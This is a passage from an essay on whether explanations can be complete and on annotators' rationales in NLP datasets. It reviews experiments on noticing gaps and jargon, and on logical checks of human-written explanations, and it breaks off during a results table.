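Lawson's pictures test whether people know particular steps, but her participants had not explained a bicycle first, so we can't tell which steps they would have mentioned. The experiments by Slugoski and colleagues on George's fight at school did collect explanations, and participants had already read everything they left out. Together, the experiments show that people sometimes don't know a step and sometimes leave out one they know, but not how often each happens in ordinary explanations.

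The test would probably find both economy and ignorance in the same explanation. Someone who says that you push the pedals and the wheels go round has left out that a bicycle has two wheels, but could obviously add it. The same person may well not know where the chain goes, since 36% of the non-experts who got no hint drew it in the wrong place. Economy can also hide ignorance, because a speaker whose short answer satisfies listeners has no reason to find out whether they could have given a longer one.

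The test's result would also depend on the kind of gap. The annotator who explained the sentence about men in green hats could certainly have supplied the obvious premises if asked. It is harder to guess how the annotator would have explained why "appear to be attending" was good enough.

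## Can people tell when an explanation is incomplete?

Most people readily judge one explanation to be more complete than another, though philosophers may doubt that any explanation can be complete. These judgments matter because listeners stop asking questions once an explanation seems complete, and a teacher or editor who sees no gap will not ask the writer to fill it. People notice some gaps but miss others, and some features of an explanation obscure gaps without filling them.

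### Two people and a sewing machine

The psychologist Naomi Miyake watched pairs of people work out how a sewing machine makes its stitches. Cole, Miyake and Newman (1983), in *Proceedings of the Conference on Joint Problem Solving and Microcomputers*, report that people moved from not understanding to understanding, and then to a "deeper non-understanding". For example, a pair might be satisfied that the needle pushes a thread through the cloth, where it loops around a second thread underneath. Then one of them wonders how a loop can get around a thread that has no free end, and they feel that they understand less, even though they know as much as before.

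According to Korman and Khemlani, people in Miyake's full study, published in 1986, alternated between feeling that their understanding was complete and feeling that it needed more work. Noticing that something was missing helped them ask a specific question about it. Eventually they stopped making progress, either because they could not find out more or because they did not recognise what they didn't know. People who don't notice a gap in their understanding have no reason to think their explanation is incomplete.

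Miyake thought that putting things into words can hide gaps, because once people have described part of a machine, they tend to treat it as settled and find it harder to break down further. A partner helps because two people rarely describe the same thing in the same way. In Miyake's pairs, one person usually did the task while the other monitored. Someone who reads an explanation alone has no partner to offer a different description.

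### Judged gaps and judged quality

People tend to think less of explanations when they see gaps in them. In Zemla and colleagues' (2017) study of Reddit answers, 235 participants each rated one of 24 answers for quality and other features, including whether it had gaps. The answers that people judged more incomplete also got lower quality ratings (a correlation of −0.65).

This correlation is strong, but it does not show that people disliked the answers because of the gaps. Quality ratings were even more closely related to how well written an answer seemed (0.79), and readers may have been more forgiving of gaps in fluent answers. Zemla and colleagues also counted the steps between each answer's causes and the thing it explained. They expected answers with more steps to have fewer gaps and get higher ratings, but the number of steps was almost unrelated to rated quality (0.08).

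An explanation can also be good but visibly incomplete. Korman and Khemlani give the example of astronomers who propose an unseen ninth planet to explain a wobble in the Solar System. The proposal accounts for many observations but is incomplete until someone can say what the planet is made of and how it affects its neighbours.

### Korman and Khemlani's one-model theory

Korman and Khemlani think people understand an explanation by building a mental model, a small simulation of one way things could be. On their theory, an explanation seems complete if all of it fits into one model and incomplete if it takes two or more.

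They start from what it means to say that going outside causes some effect X. Strictly, the statement allows three possibilities:

- The person goes outside, and X happens.
- The person does not go outside, and X happens anyway.
- The person does not go outside, and X does not happen.

The statement "If the person goes outside, X happens" excludes only the case in which the person goes outside and X does not happen. Keeping the other three possibilities in mind takes effort, so people usually think only of the one in which the person goes outside and X happens.

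Suppose you start sneezing on a walk in the woods, and someone explains that being outside made you breathe in pollen, which made you sneeze. You can join the two statements into one model:

outside → breathing in pollen → sneezing

Now suppose they say instead that being outside made you sneeze and that being outside also gave you frostbite. Korman and Khemlani call this a common-cause explanation, because one cause has two effects. They think it takes two models:

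outside → sneezing
outside → frostbite

A common-effect explanation has two causes and one effect, such as "being outside made you sneeze, and having a cold made you sneeze." This also requires two models, because a single model would suggest that the cold and being outside worked together.

The argument is less convincing for common causes. If being outside always causes both sneezing and frostbite, then anyone who is outside has both, and one model can include the cause and its two effects. Korman and Khemlani accept that some people may use background knowledge to combine the two models, but they expect the explanation to seem incomplete to people who do not.

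They tested the theory by asking people to imagine they were teachers marking students' explanations. The explanations were about invented things, such as a factory device called a Zindo, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. A student might explain that releasing a valve causes the Zindo to engage a pump, and that engaging the pump causes it to narrow an aperture. Participants rated each explanation from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete).

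| Explanation | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain with one step (A causes C) | 2.71 | not included |
| Chain with two steps (A causes B, B causes C) | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| Common cause (A causes B, A causes C) | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| Common effect (A causes C, B causes C) | 3.02 | 2.83 |

In both experiments, people rated two-step chains as more complete than the other two-statement explanations, as the theory predicts. The differences in the second experiment were about half a point, and even the chains scored only a little above the middle of the scale.

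The one-step chains are a problem for the theory. "A causes C" fits into a single model, so it should have seemed complete, but it got the lowest rating. Korman and Khemlani treat explanations that give a single cause, without saying what led to it, as an exception. They left one-step chains out of the second experiment so that every explanation would have two statements.

A simpler interpretation of the results is that people were looking for a step between a cause and the event they had to explain, which was always C. In the two-step chain, B is that step and gives some idea of how A leads to C. The other explanations had no such step. In the common-cause explanation, B does not help to explain C at all, so it gives the same information about C as the one-step chain. People looking for a middle step would rate the two-step chain highest and the rest lower, as they did in the first experiment.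 The second experiment cannot rule this out, because only the chains had a middle step.

Korman and Khemlani have also tested whether people notice a break inside a longer chain of events. In three experiments summarised in *Explanatory Completeness* (2017), participants read such chains and chose which questions to ask about them. They could detect the breaks. Many also asked about the first event, as if it needed explaining too, like the five-year-old who asked how the first person was born.

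The two researchers extended the theory in a 2020 paper in *Acta Psychologica*. According to the abstract in *New theory on explanatory completeness*, a post announcing the paper, a gap anywhere in an explanation forces people to keep several models in mind. In four experiments, participants preferred explanations that fit one model, whether they were asked about completeness directly or only implicitly. These results are better evidence that people are sensitive to how the parts of an explanation connect than that they count models.

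However, the gaps in these studies are mostly places where one statement does not connect with the next. An explanation can have no such gaps and still leave out almost everything about the mechanism. For example, "Breathing in pollen caused sneezing" leaves out how pollen causes sneezing, but it connects with the statement before it, so the whole chain seems complete. Similarly, if the car owner said that the night was cold, the cold froze the water and the ice cracked the radiator, few listeners would notice that the owner had not said whether the radiator was full.

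People may even fill a gap without noticing it. Kominsky, Baker and colleagues (2020) describe research with videos in which someone draws back a leg to kick a football and the ball then flies towards the goal. Viewers tend to remember seeing the kick even if the video left it out. The research is about memory for events rather than explanations, but a reader who supplies an obvious missing step could make the same mistake and later believe the writer had included it.

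### How jargon hides a gap

Readers cannot supply a missing step in a subject they know nothing about. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied what they do instead, in nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 participants. One of the questions was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The researchers wrote several answers:

- **Circular:** burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, which leads to cancer. Since cancer is uncontrolled cell replication, this hardly adds anything to the question.
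- **Circular with jargon:** the same answer, with a note that the change is in "base excision repair", one of the ways cells mend their DNA.
- **Complete:** the candles release chemicals that attach to people's genetic material and damage it, so that bladder cells replicate out of control.

There was also a complete answer with jargon, and a "minimal" answer that gave only part of the mechanism. In the first three experiments, the researchers either added jargon to an answer or replaced ordinary words with it, which kept the length about the same. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how satisfying it was and on how comprehensible it was. The table shows by how many points jargon changed the ratings.

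| Answer | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, words replaced | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 (not significant) | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Replacing ordinary words with jargon made only the circular answers more satisfying, even though people found the jargon versions harder to understand.

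Cruz and Lombrozo think this happens because people notice the gap in a circular answer and then assume that the jargon fills it. To test this, they asked 1,014 participants how many gaps they saw in explanations, defining a gap as missing information that a complete explanation needs. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular answers by 0.80 of a point but did not significantly change satisfaction with complete ones (−0.04). It also made people see fewer gaps, especially in the circular answers. The change in perceived gaps statistically accounted for a little over half of jargon's effect on satisfaction with circular answers.

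The writer's apparent expertise alone does not explain why jargon made incomplete answers more satisfying. Jargon also made the writers of complete answers seem more expert, but it did not make those answers more satisfying.

Jargon made circular answers more satisfying even when it was meaningless. In another experiment, the researchers replaced real terms with invented ones, so that "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Circular answers with these words still seemed more satisfying, and seemed to have fewer gaps, than answers without them. The same happened when the researchers presented the answers as social media posts, with invented words such as "bensatonicity". In both experiments, the change in perceived gaps accounted for the whole increase in satisfaction.

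In these analyses, the same people rated gaps and satisfaction at about the same time, so someone who liked an answer for any reason could have rated it better on both. The next two experiments are more convincing because the researchers tried to make people notice the gaps and then checked whether satisfaction fell.

In one of them, participants rated an answer, spent at least 30 seconds on a follow-up question about it, and rated it again. Only the complete answers contained the information needed to answer the follow-up question. For example, people who had read about the candles had to explain how dangerous chemicals change cell replication. Working on the follow-up question reduced the amount by which jargon raised the ratings of circular answers by 0.41 of a point. The researchers' estimates imply a drop from about 0.95 to 0.55.

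In the other study, 512 people read circular answers and then wrote their own explanations. Afterwards, their satisfaction with the answers that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, and they saw more gaps in those answers. Their satisfaction with the answers without jargon rose by 0.13 points, so jargon's advantage fell by about half, from roughly 1.1 points to 0.5.

Both remedies helped, but neither removed the effect. The follow-up experiment also shows that people judge completeness only roughly. On a scale where 7 means many or large gaps, participants rated circular answers about 4.8 on average and complete answers about 3.9. They could tell the two apart, but they also saw plenty of gaps in answers the researchers had written to be complete.

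Being satisfied with jargon can be reasonable. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that a reader may treat an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something experts understand. Given the division of cognitive labour, this is often the best a reader can do. But the reader has no way to tell if the term is meaningless or fails to fill the gap in the explanation. The experiments used only five topics, all probably unfamiliar to the participants, and more sceptical or better-informed readers might react differently.

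### Judging one's own explanations

Writers might know better than readers what they left out of an explanation. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, asked 51 students to explain a can opener, piano keys, a car ignition, a flush toilet and a zip. The students' average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.23 to 3.54 after they wrote the explanations. The students then judged how complete and accurate each of their explanations had been, without rereading them.

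The students knew they had left things out. On average, they thought they had given 43% of the possible information. They were fairly confident they had included the big, important parts (4.52 out of 7), but much less confident about the small details (2.93).

Participants' ratings of their own understanding fell further when they thought they had covered less, especially when they thought they had missed big parts. For every ten percentage points less of the possible information covered, ratings fell about 0.23 of a point further, other things being equal. Missing small details made no significant difference. Ratings also fell further when explanations had fewer causal links, as in the later study by Wilson and Marsh.

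Whether students thought their explanations were accurate did not predict the fall in their ratings. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people may care more about covering the whole process than about getting each part right, or may assume that whatever they wrote is correct. But students who thought they had included the big parts also tended to think those parts were accurate (a correlation of 0.80), so the two judgements are hard to separate. Another problem is that students judged completeness after they had lowered their ratings, and someone who had just decided that they did not understand a zip might well conclude that their explanation was incomplete. Wilson and Marsh think this is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

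The results also suggest that people's sense of how complete their explanation is relates only loosely to what they have written. Students' estimates of how much of the possible information they had given correlated only weakly to moderately (0.33) with the number of causal links in their explanations. Counting links is a rough measure, since a zip may need fewer than a car ignition and a link can be wrong. Still, if people could judge well how much of a mechanism they had described, the correlation would probably be stronger.

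Cruz and Lombrozo found that writing an explanation helped people predict how good readers would find it, but even afterwards they had only a rough idea. They asked 421 other people to rate explanations from the writing experiment, then compared those ratings with the writers' own judgments. When writers had started from an answer without jargon, their judgments before writing correlated weakly with readers' ratings (0.15), and their judgments after writing correlated more strongly (0.30). When writers had read an answer with jargon but did not use the jargon themselves, their judgments before writing were the least accurate (0.06), and improved only to 0.16 afterwards.

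Readers' ratings are not a perfect standard either. When writers had read an answer with jargon, fewer than a quarter of their explanations kept it. Readers rated those explanations 0.92 points higher than explanations based on an answer without jargon, so the jargon seems to have raised the ratings of the new explanations too.

### What a reviewer's approval shows

When a reviewer approves an explanation as complete, that is some evidence that its statements connect, since people usually notice a break in a chain of causes. It is also evidence that the explanation works for readers who know about as much as the reviewer. If the reviewer supplied a missing premise from common knowledge, those readers can probably supply it too.

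A reviewer's approval is weak evidence that an explanation covers the mechanism. Someone who doesn't know how a radiator cracks may be satisfied by a chain of causes with no obvious gap, or by an unfamiliar technical term, while someone who does know may supply the missing steps without noticing. The approval alone would not show which had happened.

An explanation's plausibility is weak evidence that it is true. *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary of work by Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and others, reports that people are less likely to notice contradictions between statements once they have a plausible explanation, whether or not it is true. A reviewer who reads a plausible reason for a wrong label may therefore be less likely to spot the mistake.

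A reviewer could approve the explanation of the sentence about men in green hats without noticing an important gap. Most reviewers would rightly not object that the annotator failed to say that a gay pride festival is a festival. But they might overlook the words "appear to be" just as easily, although the choice between entailment and neutral depends on them. Reviewers also can't tell from the explanation how the annotator chose the label.

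An objection is more useful if the reviewer names a particular gap, because someone else can then check whether the gap exists and matters. A low completeness rating is harder to interpret, because people saw gaps even in Cruz and Lombrozo's complete answers.

Reviewers could find more gaps if they had to use the explanation before approving it. They could answer a question that only a full explanation would help with, or write their own explanation and compare the two. A second reviewer could describe the same thing independently, as Miyake's partners did for each other. Reviewers may still miss some gaps with these methods. A formal check of whether the conclusion follows can reveal a missing premise regardless of how complete the explanation seems.

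## Two views of annotators' rationales: ground truth or partial reports

Researchers who build datasets have to decide how to use annotators' rationales. Some treat a rationale as ground truth that they can use to train a program and to grade the program's own reasons. Others treat it as a partial report that leaves out much of the annotator's reasoning and may not match what went on in their mind.

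### The case for ground truth

A label gives a program very little to learn from. If the program learns only that a review of several hundred words is positive, it needs many more reviews to work out which words mattered. The annotator has to read the review anyway and can mark the important words with little extra work.

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, tried this with film reviews. One of them marked phrases that supported the known verdict in 1,800 reviews, between eight and nine phrases per review on average. They then trained a classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights to get a score:

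1. Take a positive review, x, and one of its marked phrases.
2. Make a copy of the review, v, without that phrase.
3. Adjust the weights, w, so that the original scores higher than the copy by at least a set margin μ. In symbols, w·x − w·v ≥ μ.

For a negative review, the copy should score higher than the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of its errors. Three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long to mark phrases and choose a label as to choose a label alone. The extra time may be worthwhile, because with that many reviews, adding more improved accuracy little, while adding rationales still helped.

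Free-text explanations can also include knowledge that is not in the text. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected free-text explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs from 6,325 online workers. The workers saw both sentences and the label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The website rejected exact copies of either sentence. The researchers also searched for uninformative stock phrases, such as "just because" followed by the whole premise, and collected new explanations to replace the 11% that contained one.

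Camburu and colleagues give a good reason to want explanations as well as labels. The task requires both sentences, but a program given only the hypothesis still got 66 of 100 labels right, because certain words predict the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. A similar program that wrote explanations got only about 7 of 100 right. A correct explanation is therefore much better evidence that a program has used both sentences than a correct label is.

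*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) combined seven datasets into one benchmark that scores a program's highlights partly by how much they overlap with highlights made by people.

| Dataset | Task | Items | Who marked the evidence | Share of text marked (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Find what a medical trial reported | 9,900 | Medical experts | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia | 10,700 | Researchers matched passages; crowdworkers marked 199 articles | 6.6% |
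| Movie Reviews | Decide if a review is positive | 2,000 | A researcher | 9.4% |
| FEVER | Check a claim against a text | 110,000 | Crowdworkers | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Answer questions that need several sentences | 32,000 | Crowdworkers | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Answer common-sense questions | 10,900 | Crowdworkers | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Natural language inference | 569,000 | Crowdworkers | 27.3% |

On six of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared the words that different people highlighted in the same texts. Agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people independently mark much the same words, the choice is probably not just one annotator's whim, and when a program marks quite different words, the difference needs an explanation.

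*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) lists 65 datasets of explanations. These include highlights, free text, and "structured" explanations, such as chains of facts that lead to an answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović accept that rationales can serve as ground truth, but only with care. They recommend that researchers publish the exact instructions, have other people judge and edit the explanations, and collect several for each item, because there may be more than one correct explanation. One careless annotator can spoil many explanations. In one version of CoS-E, "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] appears as the explanation for 529 different questions.

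### Rationales and reasoning chains in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still score a program's highlights by their overlap with human ones. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech, describes this as the standard method, and *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) calls strong overlap a good sign that a program has chosen sensible words. The benefit of training on human highlights is less certain. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found that such training could help a program classify texts from a new subject area, but not consistently across tasks and programs.

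*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses experts' written reasoning as a marking scheme for language models. Ten experts wrote out the reasoning for 500 hard medical questions step by step, and a second language model counted how many of those steps appeared in a model's answer. These scores correlated strongly with experts' own marks (0.68 to 0.87). The correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27 when the second model judged answers without the experts' steps, so the human rationales clearly helped it to judge them.

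One question is about a stroke patient who develops a fever and cough after a week in hospital. The experts' rationale has three steps: the tests suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests pneumonia caught in hospital, and the most common cause of early cases in patients who are not on a ventilator is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The model got the first two steps but named the wrong bacterium, so it scored two out of three. Even the experts' rationale leaves out why pneumonia that begins after a week counts as early.

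In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without human reasoning because a computer can check the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned by trial and error. It was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, but not for reasoning as a person would. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The developers argue that copying human reasoning introduces human biases and limits a model to what people can already do. But the first version mixed languages and was hard to read, so they trained the next one on several thousand examples written in a more conversational, human style.

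In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) compared human-written and model-written solutions as training data. Former competitors in mathematics contests wrote detailed solutions to 50 problems and revised them three times. A model trained on these solutions got between 3.9% and 5.5% of a set of new problems right, compared with 19.3% when it was trained on another model's solutions to the same 50 problems. Du and colleagues suspect the human solutions did worse partly because several people wrote them, which made their style inconsistent.

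Human rationales have also lost some authority when researchers check exam questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of language models. They checked each question and answer for correctness, but used the rationale mainly as a clue that something else might be wrong. Ten of the 19 kinds of error they list are for rationales, including leaving out a critical assumption.

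### The case for partial reports

Tan objects to the assumption that people can give valid explanations that are all equally good as ground truth. Tan begins the argument by dividing what researchers call explanations into three kinds.

A proximal mechanism gives the immediate steps from the text to the label, as in the longer explanation of the album's release date. Evidence is the text that an annotator highlights. A procedure is a rule that someone can follow without understanding why it works. For example, someone can check whether the words "and his wife" come between two people's names to decide whether a news story describes them as married. A program could apply this rule directly, but the rule contains nothing about what marriage is. Researchers who treat all three as interchangeable may score a program's mechanism against an annotator's list of words.

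Tan then argues that someone who can label a text may still be unable to explain the label. On some tasks, such as predicting which tweets will become popular, people can't reliably choose the label either, because the answer depends on events outside the text. On others they know the answer but not the reasons, as when most people know that one should not slap a stranger but might struggle to set out the moral theory behind it. Wilson and Keil described the same gap between predicting and explaining with the car ignition.

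One of Tan's examples from e-SNLI goes wrong in a different way. The premise is that several bikers are on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition. This doesn't follow, and it has nothing to do with the hypothesis, which repeats part of the premise. The annotator probably understood why the label was entailment, but had so little to explain that they looked for something else to write.

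Finally, even people who do know a valid mechanism leave out axioms and steps of deduction. Tan wrote the explanation of the album example specifically to show a mechanism, and it is more careful than most. Besides its two steps, which link "it" to the album *No Way Out* and the date to "released", a strict derivation would need at least the following:

- The claim and the text are about the same *No Way Out*, not two works with the same title.
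- "It" does not refer to Puff Daddy, whom the text also mentions, because people don't normally call a person "it".
- A phrase like "on July 1, 1997" gives the time of the event that it modifies.
- The last number in such a date is the year.
- Whatever happens on a certain day happens in the year that contains that day.
- The album had only one release, since the claim is about "the year" it came out.
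- A reader may replace "it" with the name of the thing it refers to.

Nobody would dispute most of these premises, and a rationale that included them all would be tiresome to read. But the ones about the title and the single release could easily be false in a similar case, such as a book with several editions. In that case, an annotator who left them out could be hiding a real doubt about the label.

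### How the question changes the answer

Researchers seldom ask annotators why a text has its label, because answers to such an open question might be of little use. Instead, they ask a proxy question, a more concrete instruction such as "highlight the words that support the label". Tan shows that these instructions differ even between datasets for the same task.

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators for "the most important words and phrases" that would tell someone to see a film. In 2020, Sen and colleagues asked for "ALL words that reflect this sentiment". Suppose a review reads, "A warm, funny film with a lovely score. Go and see it." An annotator given the first instruction might mark only "go and see it", while one given the second should also mark "warm", "funny" and "lovely". A program that marked all four would match the second annotator exactly, but would seem to have made three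 mistakes if judged against the first.

The benchmark data suggest that the effect is large. DeYoung and colleagues hired new annotators to mark all the evidence in film reviews, and they marked 19% of the text in a sample of 50, compared with 7% to 9% in the original data. Some of this difference may come from the people rather than the instruction, since annotators in the 2007 study varied from about 5 to 11 phrases per review. But medical experts who marked all the evidence in trial reports also marked about three times as much text as the original annotators had.

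Many gaps in rationales exist because researchers asked for them. Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they didn't have to mark everything and could skim plot summaries. In a dataset for checking scientific claims, annotators had to remove any sentence if the remaining evidence was sufficient without it. Camburu and colleagues told annotators to focus on what was not obvious and, for entailment, to justify only the parts of the hypothesis that were missing from the premise.

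That last instruction helps to explain the sentence about men in green hats. Nearly every word of the hypothesis, "Men are attending a festival", is already in the premise, so the annotator had almost nothing to justify. The explanation, "The men are attending the festival", differs from the hypothesis only in its articles, which was presumably enough to pass the check for exact copies. It need not mean that the annotator was ignorant, or even that they thought about what a reader could supply. When Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand, they found error rates of 19.6% for entailment, 7.3% for neutral pairs and 9.4% for contradictions. They attribute the higher rate for entailment partly to pairs like this one, and partly to annotators who saved time by giving only one of several reasons.

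For some labels, annotators have nothing to mark. If a comment contains no personal attack, no particular words show this. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise researchers to check whether highlights can explain a label before collecting any. Later users of a dataset often cannot find out what the annotators were asked. Tan could not work out the exact question in 8 of 18 papers that collected free-text explanations.

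### Does an incomplete rationale fail as ground truth?

A rationale's incompleteness doesn't by itself prevent it from being ground truth, because whether a gap matters depends on how the rationale is used. For example, a correct list of twenty French rivers can be used to confirm that the Loire is in France, but not to show that a river missing from the list is somewhere else. Tan also says that incomplete explanations can be very useful, provided researchers find out what people tend to leave out.

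Omissions from rationales may hardly matter for training. When Zaidan and colleagues kept the rationales for only half of the 1,600 reviews, accuracy was 91.7%, almost as high as the 92.2% with all of them. Their method compares a review with a copy that lacks a marked phrase, and never treats unmarked phrases as irrelevant, so an omission gives the program less to learn from but doesn't teach it anything false. They suspected that a "lazy annotator" might be more useful than a thorough one, because the phrases people notice first may be the best ones to learn from.

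The researchers who began the work on annotators' rationales treated them as partial reports and got good results from them. They wrote that marking phrases reflects an annotator's decision "imperfectly and incompletely", and Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, built a model in which the annotator chooses what to mark partly at random.

Gaps matter more when a program learns to write its own explanations. A program trained on thousands of entailment pairs whose explanations repeat the hypothesis will probably learn to repeat it too. Its explanations may then closely match the human ones but be useless to a reader who wants to know why the label is right.

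How much an annotator's omissions affect a program's score depends on what the score counts. If the program loses marks for highlighting words that the annotator did not, every omission by the annotator can be counted as an error by the program. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that researchers who want programs to mark all the evidence must score them against human highlights that also mark all of it. The medical test avoids part of this problem because it counts only how many of the expert's steps a model included, without penalising extra steps. However, a model that reached the right diagnosis by a different valid route would still lose marks.

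A more complete rationale would not solve that problem, since several different rationales can be correct. Several different labels can also be correct. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation and criticises treating disagreement between annotators as noise. *Position* (2026) adds that there is no standard way to record the limits of crowdsourced labels, so researchers who later use the dataset may not know about them.

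Even a complete human rationale does not show what a program relied on. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) gives the example of a program that, because of a bias in its training data, might predict cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. If the program highlights the hospital's name, the highlight correctly shows what it relied on, but will not overlap with that of a doctor, who would mark the symptoms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats human rationales as a test of whether a program's reasons seem plausible to people, not of whether they are its real reasons.

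False rationales are harder to excuse than incomplete ones. The explanation about the bike competition would be a bad model answer for almost any purpose, and adding premises would not fix it. Tan points out that people can also write explanations for wrong labels. In the 2007 study, two annotators who disagreed about a review's verdict sometimes marked the same words as evidence. One such passage begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", which anyone could quote in support of either verdict.

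### Three questions that divide the two views

People who regard rationales as ground truth often expect a rationale, together with the text, to entail the label. Whether it must do so depends on the subject. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires only that each step be medically defensible given the evidence, because doctors often have to reason from symptoms to the most likely cause. In natural language inference, the label is itself a judgment about what follows from what, so it seems fair to ask whether the explanation is enough to determine the label.

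Researchers may also want an honest report of how the annotator reached the label. The e-SNLI annotators could not give one in the ordinary sense, because they received the label with the sentences and only had to justify it. Du and colleagues noticed something similar in mathematics, where people usually write up a solution after finding it and often put conclusions before the steps that led to them. For the last revision, the volunteers rearranged the steps into the order in which someone might discover them, but the model trained on this version still solved only 4.5% of the new problems.

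Whether rationales improve models is a separate question, and a rationale could do so without being either a proof or an honest report. Film-review classifiers improved with a few marked phrases per review, while e-SNLI's explanations barely changed label accuracy (83.96% with them and 84.01% without). Du and colleagues trained a model on 50 machine-written solutions that all ended in the wrong answer. It got 21.2% of the new problems right, slightly more than the 19.3% it got right after training on correct solutions.

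## Do written rationales entail the answers they support?

A rationale and the text it is about together entail an answer if the answer must be true whenever both are true. Readers can't judge this reliably, because they often supply a missing step without noticing. Logicians and computer programs can check it more strictly, and since 2021 several groups have run such checks on datasets of human explanations.

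### How to check an explanation

The check has three steps:

1. Turn the item into an argument. The premises are the original text and the sentences of the explanation, and the conclusion is the answer. For a multiple-choice question, one puts the correct answer into the question to make a statement.
2. Translate the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with exact symbols for words such as "all", "some", "not" and "if".
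3. Add the negation of the conclusion to the premises, and work out whether all of these statements could be true together. If they could not, they are "unsatisfiable", and the premises entail the conclusion.

A set of premises S entails a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, if and only if S ∪ {¬C} is unsatisfiable.

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, apply this check to P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with step-by-step solutions written by people. One problem is about computer monitors in a lab. The first step of its solution concludes that a monitor called LG34 is cheaper than its original price, and cites two premises:

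- LabMonitor(LG34): LG34 is a monitor in the lab.
- ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x)): every monitor in the lab is cheaper than its original price.

To test this step, a program adds ¬Discounted(LG34), meaning that LG34 is not cheaper, to the two premises. The premises imply that LG34 is cheaper, so the three statements cannot all be true, and the step passes.

Premises that contradict each other would pass this test with any conclusion, because they can never all be true. Ansari and Liza therefore first check that the premises are consistent.

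Translating the English into formulas can also add missing information before the test begins. The English premise in this problem is only that LG34 "is equipped in the lab", but whoever wrote the formula added that LG34 is a monitor. Because the program tests the formulas, a step can pass even when its English version leaves something out.

### The bean plant explanation

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, checked by hand explanations from e-SNLI and from two datasets of multiple-choice science questions, WorldTree and QASC. WorldTree's explanations average six sentences, while QASC's have two, which annotators chose from a fixed collection of facts.

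A WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants changes in the environment do not affect: leaf colour, seed type, bean production or plant height. The correct answer is seed type, and the explanation is, in slightly shortened form:

1. A plant's type of seed is an inherited characteristic.
2. Inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones.
3. An organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics.
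4. A plant is an organism.
5. A bean plant is a plant.
6. "Trait" means the same as "characteristic".

This explanation does not entail its answer, even though it is detailed enough to include the fact that a bean plant is a plant. Suppose the answer is wrong and a change in the environment does affect a bean plant's seed type. Statements 5, 1 and 2 imply that seed type is not an acquired characteristic. That would contradict our supposition if the environment affected only acquired characteristics, but statement 3 does not include the word "only". Someone could therefore accept all six statements and still think that the environment affects inherited characteristics too.

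Valentino and colleagues allow the explanation to mean "only", because everyday generalisations are often vague about which way an implication runs. Even then the argument is not valid. The question is about *changes in* the environment, and statement 3 is about the environment itself. The explanation needs one more premise:

- If a change in an organism's environment affects a characteristic, the environment affects that characteristic.

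Now the proof works. If a change in the environment affects seed type, then the environment affects it. A bean plant is an organism, so by the "only" version of statement 3, its seed type is acquired. But we already know that it is not acquired, so the supposition was false. (Statement 6 turns out to be unnecessary, because statement 1 already calls seed type a characteristic.)

Valentino and colleagues class this explanation as missing a plausible premise. The premise about changes is harmless, and most people would find it odd to see written down. The claim containing "only" matters more, and it is doubtful because a plant's height, one of the wrong answers, depends both on what the plant inherits and on where it grows. By reading the explanation charitably, they made it nearly valid but also added a premise that a biologist would reject.

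### Results for three datasets

Valentino and colleagues put each explanation into one of five classes. From e-SNLI they used only pairs with the label entailment.

| Class | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, and every premise needed | 12.24% | 17.65% | 31.37% | 20.42% |
| Valid, but with unnecessary premises | 26.53% | 7.84% | 31.37% | 21.91% |
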